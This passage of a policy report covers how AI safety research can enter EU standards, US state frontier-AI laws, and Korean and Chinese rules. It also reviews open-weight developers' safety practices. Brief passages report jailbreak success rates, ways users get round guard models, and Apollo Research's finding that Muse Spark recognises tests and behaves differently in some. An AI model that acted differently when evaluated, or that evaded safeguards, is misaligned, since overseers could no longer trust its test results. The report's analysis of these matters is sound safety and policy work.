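A seat on a working group also costs money. An expert who gives one day a week, 46 weeks a year, for three years spends about 1,100 hours. At the Lab's top rate, that time is worth nearly $39,000, before fees and travel, and CEN and CENELEC pay none of it. A small group could reasonably pay one analyst to write text for a few clauses and find an existing committee member to present it.

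### International and American routes

ISO and IEC, the two worldwide standards bodies, jointly run SC 42, their committee on AI. Researchers join it in much the same way as they join JTC 21, through a national body or an organisation with a formal link to the committee. Its standards can reach companies on every continent. European committees also try to build on international standards, partly because world trade rules discourage countries from using their own standards to block imports.

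However, success at SC 42 doesn't guarantee a legal effect in Europe. ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for how an organisation manages AI, might have served as the standard for the AI Act's quality management rules, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable because its purpose and its concept of risk differ fundamentally from the Act's. ISO's management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard for the Act. A researcher who had spent years improving ISO/IEC 42001 would have influenced many companies but would have had to start again with JTC 21 to affect the presumption of conformity.

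Researchers who want a text to work in both places should therefore define risk as harm to people from the start. A company can usually add its commercial risks to an analysis that uses this definition, but an analysis of commercial risks may leave out the people the system harms.

The American route starts earlier and is more open. In 2025 NIST began a pilot project called "zero drafts", in which it collects contributions from the public, writes a text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included testing and the documentation of models and datasets. Researchers can contribute without paying a fee or holding a national appointment, and they can see the text while it is still easy to change. The standards body may rewrite the draft, and the resulting standard is voluntary. Because the project began as a pilot, a group should ask NIST whether it still accepts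 contributions on a subject before preparing any.

Text written elsewhere can become a European standard. ETSI, the third European standards body, published EN 304 223 on the security of AI systems in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on British and American security guidelines and on a British government code of practice that went through international consultation in 2024. ETSI first issued a technical specification and then turned it into a full standard. The British government plans to revise its code to match.

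Government agencies wrote the original documents in that case, and they have far more standing than a university group. But outsiders could comment in the 2024 consultation, before the text reached ETSI. Standards committees often start from an existing document, so commenting during the consultation on that document may be the easiest way to change the eventual standard.

### Missed deadlines and the shortcut of October 2025

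JTC 21's expected finishing date has moved several times.

| When | Expected completion |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 30 April 2025, the date in the Commission's request |
| August 2024 | End of 2025 |
| April 2025 | Much of 2025, and 2026 for some standards |
| May 2025 | Shortly after August 2026 for most standards, with full coverage much later |
| October 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 for the key standards |

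In the 29 months between the request and October 2025, the finishing date moved back by about 20 months. Missing the original deadline had no automatic consequences because the request stayed in force.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish the standard, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version.

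For outside researchers, this last rule does the most harm. Ordinarily, a good comment at the enquiry can change the standard before anyone relies on it, but under the shortcut the first version may stay unchanged even if a comment reveals a real fault. Once the Commission cites that version, a provider who follows it gets the presumption of conformity despite the fault. The drafting group also excludes newcomers, and the working groups can only comment on drafts that would normally need their agreement.

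CEN and CENELEC replied that everyone could still comment at the enquiry, that they had consulted the stakeholder organisations, and that JTC 21 would start on the next versions immediately after publication. They also had to weigh the harm of having no standards, which would have left providers to interpret the Act for themselves. This is a fair defence of the shortcut as an emergency measure, but the promise of new versions is a less convincing substitute for the formal vote, because a committee under less pressure may take years to revise a standard already in use.

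The first result came a year later, when the Commission announced EN 18286:2026 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, and providers who follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The Commission appears to have cited no other standard in the batch by the start of December 2026, so providers still lacked official instructions for most of their technical duties.

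Delays in the standards have already helped change the law. An amending act, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, the duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, 16 months and one year earlier. The act gives late standards as one of its reasons, alongside the late appointment of national authorities.

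A slow committee can postpone the duties its standards were meant to explain. Companies that benefit from the delay have little reason to hurry, although there is no evidence that anyone deliberately stalled the drafting. The delay does help researchers, since a group with a better robustness test has about a year from December 2026 to get it into a draft, or to prepare it for the next version, before the first providers must comply.

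### The dispute over industry influence

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry into whether the Commission ensures that the standard-setting process is inclusive, transparent and accountable.

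The committee's best evidence against the charge is a survey that its own ETUC-led task group on inclusiveness began in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the survey shows that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission added that standards need industry's technical knowledge and that companies are their main users.

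The survey can't settle the dispute. Its results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's account gives no response rate. It also groups "independents" with academics and civil society, although an independent consultant may have corporate clients. The Commission has no official figures, and the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Even an accurate count of experts would be a poor measure of influence. If a committee has 60 experts from universities, charities and public bodies who each give two hours a week, and 40 from companies who each give ten, the companies supply 40% of the experts but 77% of the hours (400 of 520 a week). Those who write the most text and attend every meeting will probably shape the standard more than those who only read the drafts. This imbalance is likely when committee work is unpaid, because a company can treat an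 employee's time as a business expense.

EU grants offset some of this. The four stakeholder organisations together receive about €4.2 million a year, but that money has to cover standards on every subject, from toys to batteries.

The Commission refused to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those rules exclude people with conflicts of interest, and the Commission argued that they would bar AI companies and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good reason not to copy the exclusion, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, since a company's engineer could declare an employer and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. It also argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

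The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's highest court had established a right to see finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

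Until the rules change, nobody outside the committee can check who added or removed a clause. A researcher who gives text to a working group should also publish that text elsewhere, so others can compare it with the final standard.

### Standards for general-purpose models

By February 2026 the Commission had sent CEN and CENELEC two requests for AI Act standards, the original in 2023 and an amended version in 2025. Both concerned high-risk systems. Much of the Lab's catalogue would fit naturally under a request for standards on general-purpose models. A group that works on dangerous capabilities should follow the consultation on any such request closely, because if the request omits a subject, there may not be another chance to include it for years.

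In October 2026, the Commission also proposed changing the standards system itself. The proposal would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It would require standards bodies to ensure that academics and civil society can take part, and would guarantee free access to standards that support EU law. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies, under conditions set by law.

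That last change could help independent researchers more than a shorter timetable would, because a specification they have already published might gain official use without a committee rewriting it first. It could equally favour industry consortia, which publish far more specifications than universities do. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. Even if the process took four years, a standard the Commission requested in early 2027 would arrive in 2031, many model generations after the research behind it.

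## Serving several regulatory regimes with one piece of research

Several governments now regulate the same small group of AI models, and a developer that operates worldwide has to satisfy all of them. An outside group can therefore inform more than one regulator with one experiment, if it knows beforehand where their rules differ. The differences that matter most are which models the rules cover and how much harm counts as serious.

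### The EU Code and three state laws

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois law's most demanding duties start in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on the other two, with yearly independent audits as the main addition.

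| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 10 July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
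| Who has the full duties | Signatories | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others the provider identifies | The same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; escape from control | As in California | As in California |
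| Tests | State-of-the-art evaluations, normally with independent outsiders | Those in the developer's own framework | As in California | As in California |
| Reports | Framework and Model Report to the AI Office; serious incidents | Public framework and transparency report; incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, with machine-readable summaries |
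| Who checks | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Emergency management agency; Attorney General; independent auditor |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard. That is about right for someone designing a test. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They also require a developer's safety framework to cover the same ten subjects. A research group can therefore write one account of how its results fit American law and add a few lines for each state.

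All three laws require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework, but none specifies a test. In New York and Illinois, a developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A research method can therefore become binding in these states if a developer puts it in its framework. The developer can later remove the method if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the publicity may deter a company more than the money.

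The EU Code and the state laws overlap less than their lists of risks suggest. The Code covers a model that makes it much easier for people to carry out cyberattacks, whereas the state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a group measured how much a model helps amateur hackers, its results would be useful under the Code but would mostly fall outside the state definition. To serve both, the group would need a second experiment in which the model attacks on its own. Research on harmful manipulation has no obvious use under the state laws.

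All three laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing a model's weights counts. But an open-weight developer that exceeds the compute threshold and earns less than $500 million only has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model, such as its languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a risk assessment, so its report has no natural place for biology test results.

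Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can let a university test a model before release without first publishing its transparency report.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The government set the compute threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American states. Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, maintain a process for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. These duties are broad enough to accommodate most good tests, but they give developers little reason to choose a better test over a worse one. Officials promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there is little enforcement to learn from yet.

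China has no single law on frontier models. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks. The framework is voluntary, and developers pay much closer attention to a national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, because it guides the safety assessment that regulators expect before a service opens to the public. That standard lists 31 risks in five groups, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of other people's rights.

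A Chinese developer with a limited testing budget therefore has more reason to test for political content than for biological weapons risks. An outside group can still show how its biology results relate to the governance framework, which may help a developer's safety team argue for more testing. But this is unlikely to have as much effect as a clause in the service standard.

Some research carries a further risk in China. A provider could turn a better classifier for dangerous answers into a better classifier for political criticism by training it on different examples. This is a reason for caution about adapting such a tool to the Chinese service standard. A test of whether a model helps people make weapons is much harder to reuse this way.

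### A fixed core with a page for each regime

Researchers can report their findings separately from what those findings mean under a particular law. The main report would contain the method, data and results in the researchers' own terms. A result such as "34 of 100 volunteers wrote a workable plan with the model's help" belongs there because it will stay true even if the law changes. The claim that the model poses a "catastrophic risk" depends on a legal definition, so it belongs on a separate page about that law.

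The order of work matters because some omissions are impossible to repair afterwards.

1. Read the definitions in every regime of interest and note the strictest requirement on each point, such as the lowest compute threshold and the smallest number of victims.
2. List the facts that someone must record during the experiment. These include the exact model version, its training compute, which safeguards were on, how many days the testers had, and what tools the comparison group used.
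3. Run the experiment and publish the core with a version number.
4. Write a page or two for each regime. It should link the law's terms to particular results, give the date of the legal text and list the missing evidence.
5. Ask a lawyer or official who works with that regime to check the page.
6. Fill the gaps, starting with those that affect several regimes.
7. When a law changes, revise only the page about it.

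Reading the laws before starting the experiment takes a few days. A team that skips this step may learn after a year's work that its comparison group used the wrong tools and have to repeat the whole experiment.

The pages also need to suit the documents that developers file. In Illinois, developers must provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, to make claims about a model easier for others to verify. A group that publishes its scores as a structured data file, with the model version and the uncertainty in separate fields, saves the developer from copying them out of a PDF. Every state's transparency report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so the group should supply a short, accurate account of its own role.

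### One biology test under several laws

A hypothetical experiment shows where such a design works and where it fails. A university group wants to know whether an open-weight model helps people without laboratory training produce a biological weapon. It recruits 200 volunteers and asks each to plan how to grow and handle a harmless virus that resembles a dangerous one. Half use the model, which the group has trained not to refuse. The others can search the web but cannot use any AI tools. Virologists then grade the plans without knowing who used the model.

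In the model group, 34 of 100 plans are workable, compared with 20 of 100 in the web group. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.2 points:

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.062

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 26 points. The model probably helps, but the experiment can't show precisely how much.

This result fits the EU Code well. The Code's description of the risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people who want to design, develop or use such weapons, and the group has measured one of those barriers. Somebody still has to judge whether 14 points is significant. The provider would also need to know how the released version, with its refusals in place, behaves when people try to jailbreak or fine-tune it. The group can test that without recruiting the volunteers again.

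The state laws require more evidence. They refer to "expert-level assistance", and a comparison with web search doesn't show whether the model's help is as good as an expert's. The group could add 100 volunteers who get advice from a human virologist by text message. If they succeeded about as often as the volunteers with the model, that would be good evidence of expert-level help. Adding them during the original experiment is much cheaper than testing them a year later, when new volunteers may differ from the original ones and the group might have to repeat the test with the model to make a fair comparison.

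The state laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so the web group was a good choice. If its members had used a search engine that writes AI summaries, neither the developer nor its critics could use the comparison to show what was already public without AI. The researchers should also record whether the model repeated published facts or solved problems specific to a volunteer's plan, because a developer could more easily argue that the exclusion covers the repeated facts than the solutions.

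An experiment with volunteers can't show how many people an attack would harm, so the group needs a separate analysis of possible attacks, where the thresholds matter. Most of the rows below have a clear answer under the state laws but not under the Code, because the Code's description of the weapons risk sets no minimum number of victims. The middle column uses a threshold from an example framework by METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems.

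| Possible result of one attack | More than 100 deaths (METR's example) | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 deaths, little damage | Below | Below | A matter of judgement |
| 60 deaths | Below | Above | A matter of judgement |
| No human victims, $2 billion of dead livestock | Below | Above, if the disease counts as a weapon | A matter of judgement |
| 400 deaths | Above | Above | Very likely covered |

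A group that built its analysis around 100 deaths would have to re-examine the smaller attacks for the American laws. It wouldn't have to repeat the experiment, because the volunteers' plans would be the same.

The compute threshold can cause a more serious problem. The EU presumes that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations has systemic risk, but the state laws and South Korea's safety duties don't apply to it. On a page about those regimes, the group could only write that the model falls outside them. To produce evidence for them, the group would have to repeat the experiment with a larger model, because a result for a small model is weak evidence of what a larger one can do.

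A model can also cross the threshold after its original training, because the state laws count any further training by the developer. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations at first and another 2 × 10^25 on later improvements, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the improved version would count as a frontier model. It is less clear how the laws treat a company that fine-tunes somebody else's large open-weight model. California and New York define a frontier developer partly by the computing power that the developer itself used or intends to use. Illinois left that part out of its definition, which may matter to companies that build on published weights.

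For South Korea and China, the group would probably have to translate the tasks and recruit volunteers who speak Korean or Chinese. A model may refuse less often in Korean than in English, or give worse advice, and the group couldn't predict either from the English results.

Even if the experiment fits perfectly, an American developer doesn't have to mention it. The state laws require the developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, not those done by others. The Code is stronger here, because new research can give a provider a reason to reopen its risk assessment. In the states, the group can send its results to the developer and keep a record of doing so. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If it has received evidence that its model gives beginners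 useful help with biology, a later claim to the contrary will look less reasonable.

### METR's example framework

Developers who have to write a safety framework can adapt METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and combines sample wording with blanks for the company to fill in. METR put it in the public domain and revised it as the rules changed.

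| Version | Rules it follows | Languages or additions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Third draft of the EU Code | English, French and Chinese |
| 13 August 2025 | Final EU Code | More measurable thresholds |
| 18 November 2025 | Final EU Code and California's SB 53 | A key to the origin of each passage; reports on internal use |

The key in the November version shows whether each passage comes from the Code or the AI Act, from SB 53, or from METR, which added material such as example methods. If California amends SB 53, a developer can find the passages it needs to check. The key also helps researchers, because METR's additions often show where the rules leave the choice of method open. Unlike the design with a fixed core, however, the document mixes legal duties and methods on the same page, so a change to one can require edits to the other.

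The thresholds changed too. In April, METR described the dangerous level of cyber ability as attacks as sophisticated and large in scale as a state's operations. By August, it had settled on a threshold that a laboratory could measure, a 50% success rate on attack tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours.

METR's treatment of biology moved in the same direction. In April, METR listed public benchmarks, including one about laboratory protocols, and warned that there was no clear way to translate scores into real-world harm. In August, it instead used Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as reference points. Their developers had decided, as a precaution, that these models might have reached a dangerous level. METR presumes that a model with similar benchmark scores has also reached that level, unless other evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much the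 model helps people, indicates otherwise.

This gives outside researchers a well-defined job, since a good laboratory study could overturn the presumption. Either result would matter to a developer. METR leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to obtain. The state laws cover both, so a developer that copied this part unchanged would have a gap in its California compliance.

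The biology section is especially relevant to open-weight developers. In the August version, a model that reaches the dangerous level "would not be released with openly available weights." A company that adopted that sentence in a framework under one of the state laws would be bound by it, at least until it published a revision.

RAND's report on securing model weights shows how one piece of research can serve several regimes. The EU Code cites it, and METR's framework goes further than the Code by making one of RAND's security levels, SL3, a condition for developing a model that reaches the dangerous level. A developer that kept this condition in its Californian framework would have to meet it. RAND described its levels by the kind of attacker they should stop rather than by any law, which is probably one reason they are easy to reuse.

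### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley based their risk-management profile for general-purpose AI on voluntary standards instead of legislation. The profile follows the four functions in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage) and draws on guidance from ISO and IEC. It also adds advice for developers of large models, which the NIST framework covers only in general terms.

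This structure should last longer than one that follows a statute, because NIST revises its framework less often than legislatures amend new AI laws, though a developer has to work out which parts satisfy which legal duty. For a biology test, the profile helps with questions such as who should review the results and what to do about them, but the developer would still have to look up the 50-person threshold elsewhere.

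Anyone using the profile in Europe should also check how it defines risk, since the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act partly because of how that standard defines it. The Berkeley researchers are concerned with harm to the public, so any mismatch is more in wording than in substance, but officials may take the wording seriously.

A developer that needs a framework by a legal deadline can start with METR's text. A research group that wants its method to stay relevant as laws change would do better to describe it using the NIST functions and add a page for each regime.

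### Whether research can cross from one regime to another

All three state laws require a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". METR quotes this clause when explaining that its example aims to meet both the European and the Californian rules. Through this clause, a method included in the EU Code or an ISO standard could enter the frameworks that developers write for California.

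In California and Illinois, the clause requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating standards, and in New York it requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" this. A company could arguably comply by explaining that it reviews new standards every year and has adopted none. An outside group can't use the clause to force a developer to adopt a method, but can use it to ask why the developer's framework leaves out a method that an international standard includes.

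It is also unclear what counts. A standard from ISO and IEC is clearly international. A European standard from JTC 21 applies to many countries, but a developer might call it regional. The EU Code isn't a technical standard, but there is a good case that it counts as industry-consensus best practice on the points where its signatories follow it. A paper that no standard or company has adopted would not qualify under any of the three headings, however good it was. But the Code's definition of the state of the art includes the forefront of research. New work can therefore enter the European regime earlier than the American ones, so the group may want to start with Europe.

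Compliance with European rules doesn't count as compliance in New York or Illinois. New York's regulators may accept a federal rule or guidance document on incident reporting in place of the state's own reporting rule. The Illinois General Assembly provided for something similar, but only if the federal document requires independent audits. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore be enough in New York if its reporting standards were strict enough, but not in Illinois. A group that works with NIST on incident reporting should keep New York's conditions in mind while the text is still a draft.

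The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that a state senator introduced in February 2026, would have treated developers as compliant if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. It would also have shielded compliant developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. This matters to researchers who favour recognition of European rules, because under such a law a weak reading of the EU Code could also weaken the protection of people in Illinois.

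California offers researchers a more direct opening. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year how the law defines frontier models and the developers it covers, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider scientific literature, international standards, the views of academics and the open-source community, and whether outsiders can verify that a model falls under the law.

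Research on estimating training compute from public information would be useful for this review. So would evidence that some models below 10^26 operations are as dangerous as models above it, for example because they were trained on better data or use more computation when answering questions. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature. The review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so a group that wants to change the 50-person threshold in that definition has to persuade legislators some other way.

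### The cost of a shared design

One objection to serving many regimes is that researchers will keep only what all of them accept, and that this common part will be the weakest. The resulting document can follow several laws closely and still be a poor guide to safety. METR acknowledges this danger, saying it does not believe its November version is "state-of-the-art" or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The EU Code requires signatories to adopt a state-of-the-art framework, so a provider that copied the example without improving it would fall short by METR's own account.

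Researchers can avoid this by designing the core for the strictest requirement on each point. In the biology experiment, they would block AI tools in the web group because of the state laws, and remove the model's refusals because a serious attacker would do so. The evidence would then be better than the less strict regimes require.

But a strict design costs more, because adding the volunteers who get advice from a virologist increases the total from 200 to 300. If the group can only afford 200, it has to split them into three arms of about 67, and the standard error of the main comparison rises from 6.2 to 7.6 points. With the same success rates, the 95% confidence interval would then run from about −1 to 29 points, so the group could no longer rule out that the model makes no difference. It would have weakened its evidence for the EU to produce some for California. With a fixed budget,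 it is better to answer one regulator's question properly and list the missing evidence for the others.

The pages about individual laws also go out of date quickly. New York's governor signed the first RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A page written on the day of the first signing would have been out of date 98 days later, before the law took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The final law dropped the cost condition, so a model that took $80 million to train could now be covered.

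More changes are likely. New York's new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, California will review its definitions every year, and the Commission may raise the EU's compute threshold. If a group follows six regimes that each change twice a year, and each update takes two days, it needs 24 working days a year for updates. Few research grants cover this work after the project ends. A group without the money can put an expiry date on each page, or leave the updates to a law clinic or an industry body that already follows the legislation.

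## What Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have adopted

Open-weight developers readily use tests, datasets and lists of harms that outsiders have published, but have adopted few practices that could delay or stop a release. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have each released a guard model, a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. Only Meta has published a safety framework, which it applies mainly to models whose weights it keeps private.

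Meta now releases the weights of only some of its models. Its strongest models in 2026, the Muse Spark series, are closed. In August it released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, its first open model in the 16 months since Llama 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). On that firm's index of general ability, Glimmer scored 35 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57.

Much of the outside evidence on the four developers comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices, and from CAISI, which tested three DeepSeek models in 2025.

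### What developers report and what outsiders have found

In the table, "nothing found" means that no public evidence of a practice turned up. The developer may still follow it in private.

| | Meta | Mistral | DeepSeek | Alibaba's Qwen team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's account: filtering or safety training | Glimmer: safety training, no filtering listed | Nothing found | R1: safety training | Safety training of a small Qwen3 model |
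| Developer's account: tests before release | Muse Spark: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control. Glimmer: chemistry and biology, the rest inferred | Large 3: nothing found on dangerous abilities | R1: public safety benchmarks. V4: nothing found on dangerous abilities | Qwen 3.5 Max: nothing found on dangerous abilities |
| Developer's account: guard model | Llama Guard | Shieldstral | Filters for its own service | Qwen3Guard |
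| Developer's account: safety framework | Published | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Public record: EU Code | Refused to sign | Signed | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Public record: other pledges | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Chinese industry commitments, 2024 |
| Outsiders: tests of models | Apollo Research: Muse Spark often recognises tests. Glimmer: nothing found | Future of Life Institute: poor scores on safety benchmarks | CAISI: R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak | Meta: 40% of attacks on a Qwen3.6 agent succeeded |
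| Outsiders: overall grade from the Future of Life Institute | D+ | F | F | D- |

The four developers' pledges do not reliably show what they have published. Meta and Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework. Meta published one, but the Future of Life Institute found none from Mistral two years later. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU Code. The Code requires one for models with systemic risk but lets signatories send it to the AI Office without publishing it in full.

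Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, but it has published far more about its tests than Mistral has. DeepSeek and Alibaba joined Chinese industry commitments in December 2024. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments of companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference".

### How a guard model works

A guard model runs next to the main model and judges its input, its output or both. Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, takes the content, instructions on how strictly to judge it, and a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The operator can change the question at any time without retraining the guard model, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

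Shieldstral computes one number for "yes" and another for "no", and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the numbers are 2.0 and 0.5, the score is about 0.82. An operator would block this content with a threshold of 0.7 but allow it with a threshold of 0.9.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A guard model that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The operator could raise the threshold to block fewer harmless requests, but would then miss more dangerous ones.

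On a hosted service, every request passes through the operator's computers, so a user can get past the guard model only by fooling it. The guard model is a separate program, so downloading the main model doesn't provide this protection. The user can install the guard model, change its threshold or leave it out. Mistral doesn't offer Shieldstral as a hosted service, according to its *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so even a business that wants the protection has to set it up. Shieldstral can run on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so this is fairly cheap.

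Publishing a guard model also has a drawback for hosted services, since attackers can practise on their own copy until they find wording that it accepts.

A guard model can still help people who download the main model if the developer used the guard to train it. Alibaba's team released a small version of Qwen3 it had trained with Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward. The resulting tendency to refuse is in the weights, so every copy starts with it, although users can train it away.

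All three guard models draw on outside work. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in July 2024, sorts content into 14 categories. Thirteen follow a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium with academic members, and include violent crime, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. Meta added the fourteenth, abuse of tools that run code. This is a clear case of a developer adopting outside work, although Meta took part in the MLCommons group. The list doesn't settle the hardest question, which is what each category covers. Two guard models could both have a category for indiscriminate weapons but differ on whether it includes a question about growing viruses.

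Qwen3Guard, a guard model from September 2025, adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe and covers 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba's team compared it with other guard models on public tests such as HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests compiled by academics and the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

Mistral trained Shieldstral partly on public safety datasets. These datasets categorize harms differently, so Mistral converted them all into a single format of instruction, question and content. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size, but this needs an independent check. The announcement doesn't name the datasets, so the researchers who made them may never learn from it that Mistral used their work.

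### Meta's closed and open models

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes a full safety assessment that drew heavily on outside research. Meta tested the model for risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, largely with public benchmarks. It could not rule out that the model would materially help someone cause serious chemical or biological harm, so it rated the model "high risk" before safeguards.

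Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added ways to detect and deter persistent malicious use, and set up long-term monitoring of possible attackers. It concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower". Detection and monitoring work only while people use the model through Meta's service, so Meta could not have relied on them if it had published the weights.

Some of the results are unfavourable to Meta, which makes the report more credible. On AgentHarm, Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of harmful tasks, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Meta ran these comparisons itself, and nobody outside the company has reproduced all of them.

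Apollo Research also tested Muse Spark for Meta and found that it recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Meta then found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. The affected evaluations were mainly external ones whose materials were public. This is a serious problem for researchers who publish their tests, because future models may recognise the most widely used tests most easily.

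Meta examined the open model, Muse Glimmer, much less thoroughly. According to its model card, which the Hugging Face user arpecious reproduces in *Optime-30B*, Glimmer falls outside Meta's safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still tested Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology as a precaution. It did not test Glimmer separately for cyberattacks or loss of control, but inferred both ratings from Muse Spark's. Meta rated all three risks "moderate or lower".

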